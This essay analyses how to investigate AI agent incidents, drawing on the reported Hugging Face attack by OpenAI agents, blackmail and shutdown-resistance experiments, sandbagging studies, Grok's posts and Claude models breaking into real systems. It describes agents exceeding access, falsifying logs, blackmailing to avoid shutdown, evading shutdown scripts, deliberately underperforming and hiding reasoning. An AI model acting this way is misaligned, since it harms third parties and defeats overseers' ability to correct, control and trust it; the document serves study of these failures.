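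To examine the system factors, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and was rewarded for the result. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for setting it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time there, and was rewarded for that too. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level in that run, but the more serious cases increased sharply.

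OpenAI believes that agents learned to leave such messages because it had trained them to work together through an official tool. This is plausible and would explain how quickly they understood the board. But the outside investigators did not examine the training, and a tendency that grew during training did not necessarily cause the attack. To find out how much the rewards for working together contributed, OpenAI would need to compare the model with one trained without them.

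In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the mistaken belief about the scorer was an error of understanding, and carrying on after recognising that the attack was out of scope was an error of decision. The board is harder to classify. For an agent that arrived on 11 July, it was part of the context, full of encouragement and ready-made tools. But other agents had built it only days earlier, and most of them used the same model, with tendencies learned in training. OpenAI could remove the shared store or stop rewarding those tendencies. Removing the store would close one channel, but changing what is rewarded might also prevent agents from looking for another.

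### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from those days. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, so they could say little about how agents first learned to communicate through it. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested about whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover the causes in training, the quality of OpenAI's response, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

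They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. So they could read what it had written but could not repeat the task with one thing changed.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, some running to many millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysts missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident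 that they would have noticed if it had.

These problems affect some of their main conclusions more than others. The investigators counted the messages and identified the agents that sent them using searches they tested against known cases. Their claims about the agents' motives and lack of concern for human supervision depend much more on an AI analyst's interpretation. For example, they found few signs that agents wanted to deceive people rather than automatic checks, but an analyst too sympathetic to the agents could have missed some.

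In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the investigators found that agents had also falsified the recorded results of some of their actions. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they believe they missed some, and more skilful alterations would have been harder to notice. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. It may have had different logs in mind, but an investigator can't assume that a transcript is accurate just because the developer has not edited it. It is useful to check transcripts against records that the agents could not change, such as those kept by the victim.

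### The terms of access

An online critic of the investigation objected that the team was too small and its scope too narrow. The critic asked in particular why it left out the days after 13 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own computing systems. OpenAI said it chose that end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place that day. This makes sense for an inquiry into what happened to Hugging Face, but it is harder to defend if the aim is to find out what these agents were disposed to do, since the later events would be some of the best evidence.

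OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited them to thirty, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

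Wijk and colleagues say they accepted such terms because METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They worried that a difficult inquiry would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but stand by their findings. The concern is reasonable, because OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but because of it readers have more reason to rely on the reported facts than on the investigators' emphasis.

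METR had proposed a more demanding kind of investigation in late July, just before it agreed terms with OpenAI. As The Decoder reports, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators at OpenAI got some of the access it asked for:

| Access in METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI in July and August 2026 |
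|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and proposes that narrower ones publish the basic facts first. The work at OpenAI was a narrower inquiry of this kind. It produced a detailed account of the attack within six weeks of OpenAI's announcement, but largely left it to the company that had trained the model to explain how it came to behave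 this way.

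## Inferring an agent's goal from what it did

The outside investigators at OpenAI inferred the agents' main motive largely from what the agents had written as they worked. Many investigators will have less evidence. A customer who complains about the retention agent has only its emails, and the company may have kept the messages but not the reasoning behind them. An investigator then has to infer the agent's goal from its actions.

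### Weighing rival explanations

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(goal | acts) ∝ P(acts | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how probable an explanation was before anyone looked at the acts. The likelihood, P(acts | goal), is how probable those acts would be if the explanation were true. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the investigator multiplies the two numbers for each explanation, then scales the results to add up to 1.

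Suppose the retention agent went on threatening customers after some of them had complained. It may be pursuing fewer cancellations and nothing else. It may want satisfied customers but misjudge how its emails sound. Or it may be obeying text that somebody planted in an email. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of continuing after complaints | Product | Revised probability |
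|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cancellations | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Satisfied customers, misjudged tone | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Planted text | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

An agent that wanted satisfied customers would probably have softened its emails once people complained, so its persistence is strong evidence against that goal. Planted text would explain the persistence better, but it was less likely to begin with.

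If the investigator learns that the company's mail filter was off that month and that somebody had been sending hidden commands to similar firms, she might start instead from priors of 0.2 for fewer cancellations, 0.2 for misjudged tone and 0.6 for planted text. The same emails then give posteriors of 0.33, 0.07 and 0.60, making planted text the leading explanation. Two investigators could therefore interpret every email the same way and still disagree about the goal because they started from different priors. With these likelihoods, planted text leads whenever its prior is more than five-thirds of the prior for fewer cancellations.

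The most useful new evidence is behaviour that is more likely under some explanations than others. Suppose the logs show that the agent also threatened a customer who had already agreed to stay. An agent that only wanted fewer cancellations would have little reason to do that, while a planted command might cover every customer. If the probability of this second threat is 0.05 under the fewer-cancellations explanation, 0.1 under misjudged tone and 0.6 under planted text, the probability of the fewer-cancellations explanation falls from 0.83 to 0.42 and that of planted text rises to 0.50.

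Repeated behaviour is weaker evidence of an agent's goal than it seems. Treating three ignored complaints as independent evidence would raise the probability that the goal was fewer cancellations to 0.96. But Arike and colleagues found that agents become more inclined to continue patterns already in their record, so the later threats may partly be copies of the first. The calculation also divides all the probability among the listed explanations, so if the agent was trying to close conversations quickly and nobody thought of that, the other explanations will all look more probable than they should.

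### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with a complete list of possible goals, an agent's behaviour may not reveal which one it was pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward function, the scheme of points it is trying to earn, from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

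The earlier figures for 100 departing customers illustrate this. Suppose the agent chooses threats, and we try to work out how many points it gives to each kept customer and each complaint. In the table, the first row of scores is simply the number of customers kept, and the third is the number of complaints:

| Points per kept customer | Points per complaint | Discounts | Obstruction | Threats |
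|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 29 | 40 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| −1 | 2 | −26 | 20 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Threats come first, or tie for first, in every row. An agent that chose threats could therefore care only about keeping customers, mildly dislike complaints, enjoy complaints, want to lose customers but enjoy complaints even more, or care about neither customers nor complaints.

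The general argument uses the same kind of agent as Turner and colleagues' theorems, which collects a reward in each state. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* set out its main steps:

1. Let a₁ stand for the action that the agent takes. The value V of each state is its reward R plus the expected value of the next state, which a discount factor γ reduces because it comes later. If the table P₁ gives the chances of moving between states under a₁, then V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
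2. The agent's behaviour is optimal if no other action a would lead to better states on average, which means P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. The current state's reward drops out because the agent collects it whatever it does next.
3. Putting these together, the behaviour is optimal exactly when (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.
4. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition. If some reward function meets it, so does that function doubled or with a constant added, and so does the sum of any two that meet it.

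One way Ng and Russell suggested to choose among the candidates is to pick the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In the retention example, if the points for each outcome must lie between −1 and 1, this rule picks the reward function that gives one point for a kept customer and one for a complaint. The rule gives a definite answer, but that answer is little evidence that the agent values complaints.

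A better way to infer an agent's goal is to watch it in more than one environment. Suppose an agent threatens customers, and its goal could be either to keep them or to generate complaints. If a customer has signed a new contract and can't leave, threats no longer help to keep them, so an agent that wants customers should stop, while one that wants complaints should continue. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an experimenter who can freely choose what each action leads to needs only a few experiments to recover the reward function up to its scale and zero point. Those two can't be determined from behavior because they don't affect the agent's choices.

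Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that observing an agent in two environments is typically enough to identify its reward if the agent varies its actions but favours the better ones in a known way. With real data, the environments must also differ enough for the answer to withstand estimation errors. However, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when the environment has features the agents cannot influence, in some cases no number of observed agents is enough to identify the reward. For example, an agent that preferred cold days would have no way to show it in its emails, though an investigator can usually do without knowing such a preference.

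### Goals and errors of reasoning

These replies depend on knowing how well the agent chooses. The retention agent might want satisfied customers and simply be bad at judging tone, in which case its threats are a poor guide to its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes in pursuing it. They had human beings in mind, but the mathematics applies to any agent. The argument runs as follows:

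1. Divide the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. Observers see only the result, p(R) = π.
2. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. So even someone who knew what the agent would do in every situation could not rule out a single reward function.
3. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Among the shortest is a planner that just follows π, paired with a reward of zero. Another takes whatever pays most immediately, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes.
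4. Any explanation also has a mirror image, in which the agent wants the exact opposite and plans exactly backwards. The behaviour is identical and the program hardly any longer.

By step 4, the retention agent's emails are equally consistent with an agent that competently tries to keep customers and one that wants to lose them but gets every decision wrong. No one would believe the second explanation, but the emails do not rule it out.

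Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the useless ones in step 3. They point out that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating goals from biases. One objection is that these points show only that the reasonable explanation is complicated. It could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case a search for the simplest explanation would find it.

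The argument may also prove too much. A law stating that exactly this history happens would "explain" the whole history of the universe, yet physicists prefer simple theories and succeed with them. These objections weaken the conjecture, but they don't rule out the mirror image, because reversing both parts of an explanation adds so little to its length. The comparison with physics also understates the problem, because a physicist with perfect predictions has most of what she wants. An investigator who could predict every one of the agent's emails would still not know whether the company should change the agent's target or fix its sense of tone.

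People do, of course, judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that they can do so because they share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few will be enough. The likelihoods in the retention example already contained some. A figure of 0.1 for an agent that misjudges tone assumes that even such an agent would usually understand a complaint. Formally, the likelihood of a policy given a reward is

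P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all possible planners, so nobody can calculate it without first deciding how probable each way of reasoning is.

An investigator can test some of these assumptions, for example by showing the agent its own emails and asking how a customer would take them. If it reliably recognises the threats, misjudged tone becomes a weaker explanation, though an agent may recognise a threat when asked and still not notice one while writing. The developer's training records may also help, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not apply to them because it concerns inference from behaviour. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all the ambiguity from inferences based on behaviour, or all the error from the assumptions behind them, will never be realistic outside very narrow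 domains. An investigator who finds that "the agent wanted to keep customers" should therefore also state how competent she assumed the agent was.

### Intended harm, side effects and accidents

Knowing an agent's goal does not tell us which consequences of its action it intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a test under which an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, so the bomb would kill her too. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, or were wearing a bomb-proof vest, Louis would not plant the bomb. If Sibella's fate were already fixed, he would still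 plant it, so by this test he intends Rufus's death but not hers.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the test. Their version holds that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made the other action at least as good for the agent. In symbols, with π for what it did and π′ for an alternative, the condition is

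expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π

If a retention agent gains one point per kept customer and loses 0.8 per complaint, threats score 32 on the earlier figures, more than discounts or obstruction. If 80 customers were guaranteed to stay whatever the agent did, discounts would score 78.4 because they cause only 2 complaints, and the agent would drop the threats. It therefore intended to keep the customers. If 60 complaints were guaranteed instead, discounts would score −18 and obstruction 12, so the agent would still choose threats, which means it did not intend the complaints, though it foresaw them.

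The customers' fear differs from their complaints. Suppose the threats keep customers only by frightening them. If the customers were going to be frightened into staying anyway, the agent would have no need to threaten them, so by this test it intended the fear as a means to its goal. Ward and colleagues treat such intermediate steps as intended, and apply the same reasoning to a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off before it has delivered the coffee.

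| Outcome | Did the agent expect it? | Would it still have acted if the outcome were fixed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer stays | Yes | No | Intended as an end |
| The customer is frightened | Yes | No | Intended as a means |
| The customer complains | Yes | Yes | Foreseen side effect |
| A faulty mail tool replaces a discount offer with a debt notice, which frightens her | No | Yes | Accident |

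The last row depends on what the agent believed. Even a harm that fully serves an agent's goal can be an accident. Both papers discuss a case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he did not intend to run over the pedestrian.

The simple test fails in some cases. Suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and would plant the bomb to kill either. If we fix only one death, he still acts to cause the other, so the test wrongly finds that he intended neither. Both definitions therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, once fixed together, would remove the reason to act. If the set didn't have to be the smallest, any side effect could be added to it and count as intended.

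Ward and colleagues also correct a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition, under which an agent intends only the best result it thinks possible. They imagine a video service whose algorithm earns points for viewing time. The algorithm shows addictive videos, but it scores best when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't influence. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition limits intention to outcomes that the agent believes it can affect, so the algorithm intends the viewing that its videos cause.

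The verdict still depends on how the investigator describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting a man will stop it. The person at the lever intended the man's death if the model treats the collision and the death as one event, but intended only the collision if it treats them as separate events. The retention company could similarly argue that the emails gave customers second thoughts and that the fear was a by-product. An investigator would need evidence of how the threats affected people, or at least of how the agent expected them to. However, the law sometimes treats an almost certain side effect as a form of intent.

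These definitions require the agent's beliefs and scores, which nobody can read directly from a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which investigators set the outcome themselves and see whether the agent acts differently. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right even with the coin placed directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. The researchers also told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped when the user said "banana" unprompted, and kept trying when the user said "apple" instead.

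They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original if the agent always finds the best action under every change and switches actions only when the new one is strictly better. They admit that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions. One of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test finds that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence, which was supposed to change only whether the user already knew how to make C-4, also named the explosive. That may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

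The email to the customer who had already agreed to stay is an unplanned test of this kind. The agent threatened her anyway, so it was probably not trying to keep her as a customer, unless it had missed or misread her message. Investigators may find other such cases in the logs, and they can create them deliberately if they can rerun the agent.

### Reasoning traces as testimony

If the company kept the agent's reasoning trace, an investigator can treat it a little like a witness statement, which may be candid, incomplete or a justification for a decision already made. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace faithful if the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The reasoning should determine the answer and include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning should change the answer.

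Suppose an agent sends a threat, and its trace reads, "A firm reminder will help her decide." If a planted command prompted the threat, the trace omits the most important influence. If the agent would have sent the same threat with that sentence deleted, the sentence didn't cause the threat.

Researchers usually measure such omissions by planting a hint. In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave models questions with hints, some deliberately wrong, and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

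A larger study gives a more favourable picture of traces, and a worse one of the answers that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave 12 freely downloadable models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a flattering appeal to the user's opinion or a suggestion of how the grader would mark. It examined the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to:

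| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| In its answer, with or without its reasoning | 32.8% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

An investigator with only the agent's replies would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The share in which the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash.

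The two sets of results are not directly comparable. The 2026 study counted a model as influenced whenever its wrong answer matched the hint, but some wrong answers to a multiple-choice question will match by chance, and a model that ignored the hint had no influence to disclose. A model can also mention a hint to reject it and then get the question wrong for another reason. The results also came from different models, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier evidence that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the difficulty of the task affects how much causal work the reasoning does. Anthropic's researchers noted that their models did not need written reasoning to answer the questions. A long break-in or a complicated customer dispute may make a model rely more on what it writes down, so traces from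 agents could be more informative than these multiple-choice results suggest.

If a trace never mentions a planted command, how much an investigator can learn from that depends on how often models obey such commands without mentioning them. The original retention figures gave planted text a probability of 0.08. If models that obey a planted command fail to mention it only 11.8 per cent of the time, and the agent would not mention one under any other explanation, the probability falls to about 0.01. If they fail to mention it 75 per cent of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, it falls only to about 0.06. Neither rate comes from agents reading customers' email, so an investigator should be cautious about both. Searching the inbox for the planted text would be far more reliable.

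The contents of a trace are often better evidence of what the agent had taken into account than of why it acted. If the retention agent wrote "this customer owes us nothing" and then threatened her with a debt collector, it is hard to argue that the threat was an honest mistake about her account. That sentence would be evidence against an accident whether the agent was trying to meet a target or obeying a stranger's email.

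## Testing explanations by changing one condition and rerunning the agent

A reasoning trace records what an agent wrote before it acted on one occasion. If investigators can rerun the agent, they can also find out what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. In a counterfactual test, they restore the run to a chosen point, usually just before the harmful act, and change one thing, such as an instruction, the goal, a piece of evidence or the model itself. Then they let the agent continue. Because the agent may act differently each time, even in the same situation, they do this many times, with and without the change, and compare how often the harmful act occurs.

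Suppose investigators suspect that somebody planted a command in an email in the retention agent's inbox. They rerun the agent 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. If the agent threatens the next customer in 60 runs with the email and 59 without it, the command probably made little difference. If the agent threatens her in 60 runs with the email and 3 without it, the command was almost certainly a cause.

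### How a comparison can mislead

Small differences may be due to chance. If an agent does harm in a proportion p of n runs, chance typically moves the measured rate by about

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which is called the standard error. For 15 harmful runs in 100, it is about 3.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent. Even a score of zero in 100 runs would not quite rule out a true rate of 3 per cent.

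Causes can also depend on each other. Say the retention agent has a bare target and a broken discount tool, and that reruns give these invented rates of threats:

| Instruction | Discount tool broken | Discount tool working |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 60% | 5% |
| Target with a limit on complaints | 4% | 2% |

Of the 60 threats in every 100 runs, repairing the tool prevents 55 and adding the limit prevents 56. The broken tool and the missing limit were both causes, but because these reductions add up to more than 60, there is no sensible way to say what share of the threats each produced.

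A strong cause can hide the effect of a weaker one, so changing only the weaker one can make it seem unimportant. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using the product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and Kimi disclosed this to the investors in 65 per cent of runs. Changing the country to Sweden reduced the rate only to 59 per cent. After the researchers removed the main ethical and legal concerns from the files, the same change reduced the rate from 19 to 3 per cent.

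Sometimes the change does not do what the investigators intended. In another test, DeepSeek's R1 read that any model scoring above 50 per cent in arithmetic would lose some of its abilities instead of being deployed, and it often deliberately did badly. The researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure its maximum ability. R1 noticed the sentence but found reasons to disregard it, and still underperformed in 34.9 per cent of runs. In a companion post, Gerson and Aditya explain that R1 had apparently inferred that the user wanted a low score. When they rewrote the material to remove that impression, the rate dropped from about 60 per cent to between 4 and 7 per cent. An investigator who had tried only the extra sentence might have attributed the low scores to a desire for self-preservation.

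Changing one condition can also unintentionally change another. Presenting a number-guessing test as a casual game reduced one model's cheating from 76.8 to 56.5 per cent, but it also made the model more inclined to look for a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. The effect of removing test pressure alone may therefore have been larger. Aditya and Gerson recommend reading the traces from both versions to see what the model thought had changed.

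### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which agents could blackmail a fictional executive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the version that attracted the most attention. Claude could work out from company emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

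The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal they had given the agent and whether the agent was about to be replaced. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, which repeated the experiment on smaller models, reports that leading models facing shutdown blackmailed the executive in 80 to 96 per cent of runs. Some models still did so when their replacement would have pursued the same goal. No model resorted to blackmail when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement, so the agents were not simply exploiting any secret they came across.

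Many agents wrote about their own survival before sending the threat. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether those sentences affected the choice to blackmail. They took runs by four open models that had ended in blackmail, removed sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and let the models continue. If the same idea came back later, they removed it again. The idea usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing it hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned how to use the affair had a larger effect.

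Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were closer to justifications than to causes. But every rerun still included the emails about the shutdown, and a model could respond to a threat without writing about it. The test therefore rules out the statements as an important cause more convincingly than it rules out the threat.

The researchers also found that the source of an inserted sentence matters. Sentences they wrote to discourage blackmail had almost no effect, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced itself sometimes prevented blackmail altogether. An investigator who types "I should consider the consequences" into a trace and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that considering the consequences makes no difference.

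Critics objected that the scenario was artificial. Willison quotes the researchers admitting that their prompts put many important pieces of information next to each other. The system prompt also told the model to think about what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goal, which comes close to telling it to worry about being shut down.

A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. Willison reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the scenario was real. This suggests that the experiment may have underestimated the danger, but comparing these runs is not a counterfactual test, because the researchers did not control whether Claude believed the scenario. A model that was already taking the threat seriously may have been more likely to call it real.

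The replication on smaller models found large differences that size did not explain. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28 per cent of runs and Ministral 8B in 18 per cent, but the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 3 per cent, and three of the seven models never did. Adding three lines that allowed the agent to use all available information, including personal information, raised Ministral's rate from 18 to 68 per cent. An operator could easily write similar lines without thinking of blackmail.

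The count also depends on what the automatic scorer detects. After small changes to its prompt, GPT-4.1 sometimes asked an ally to make the threat, and the scorer missed this because it checked only for direct emails to the victim. However, this scenario is no longer the only reason for concern about agents harming the people they work for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

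### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked 13 models to solve maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they learned that running it again would start a script that shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script and answered more problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

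Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction told the model to comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction was said to take priority over "literally any other" instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation: the models had two conflicting instructions and did not know which came first. Its researchers ran a similar test 1,000 times for each of these versions:

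| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a message announces one | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Finish the problems first, then shut down | 100% |

A model that looked at a file before complying counted as a failure, so the 7 per cent does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in all the other runs. Under the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

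BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, published a one-week replication that used Palisade's code with o4-mini. When told to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of Palisade's 1,000 runs. BlueDot attributes the difference to its smaller sample, which is possible, though chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, resistance fell to zero.

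Google DeepMind's clearer instructions changed two things at once. They gave shutdown priority, and they told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in Google DeepMind's own test. The exact wording evidently matters a great deal, so operators may not be able to write an instruction once and rely on it.

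The two groups disagree less than they first seemed to. Palisade accepts that the models were largely trying to finish their task, and says it never claimed to have found a drive to survive. Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for survival, but argues that this test is too sensitive to ambiguous instructions to measure one.

Stopping a behaviour with an instruction does not show why the agent was doing it. If the retention agent stopped threatening people when told to, we still wouldn't know whether it had been trying to keep customers or obeying a stranger's email. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post similarly objected that a model might see that avoiding shutdown serves its goal but care more about following an explicit instruction. The last row of the table is better evidence about motive, because a model that wanted to survive for its own sake would have had the same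 reason to resist after finishing the problems. Even then, a clear instruction could have overridden a weak desire to survive.

Even so, resisting shutdown to finish a task is what Omohundro's argument about the chess robot predicts. The reruns are evidence against a separate survival instinct, but they do little to weaken that argument. They also provide little evidence about dangerous situations. As Thorstad points out, the task was harmless, most of the 13 models gave little cause for concern, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions.

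Gemini, too, often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the first version, it did so in 33 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply. In the second version, where failures were rarer, it did so in 89 per cent of such runs. A model that thinks it is supposed to outwit the shutdown script is misreading its instructions rather than defying them.

### Grok's offensive posts

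On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to post hateful messages, as The New Arab reported. xAI's explanation became more specific over the following days. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it and mentioned updating the model. The next day Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

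By 12 July xAI had traced the posts to particular lines of Grok's instructions, which it said it had found by experimenting with the instructions. It blamed these lines rather than the underlying model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. One line told Grok to "reply to the post just like a human". Another, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, led it to match the tone and context of other people's posts, even extremist ones.

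Outsiders could compare the times of the posts with the 16-hour window and read the new system prompt, which xAI published on GitHub. But they could not run the same version of Grok with and without the old lines, and xAI did not publicly report how often Grok produced such posts in either case, so they had to trust xAI's main claim that those lines caused the posts.

Even if a perfect test showed that removing the lines stopped the posts, it would not rule out the model as a cause, because telling a chatbot to reply like a human does not tell it to praise Hitler. To find out how much the model contributed, xAI would have needed to give the same instructions to other models and compare their replies. If most of them had answered an extremist politely or declined to join in, Grok's training would also have been a cause.

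### Anthropic's first diagnosis

OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which its first search had missed.

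In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden flag from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the model did have access. The prompts also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

| Model | How it came to attack a real system | What it did |
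|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded users' records and, in one run, deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise named a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Searched nearby addresses and broke into a company's system, but stopped when it recognised the company |
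| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information |

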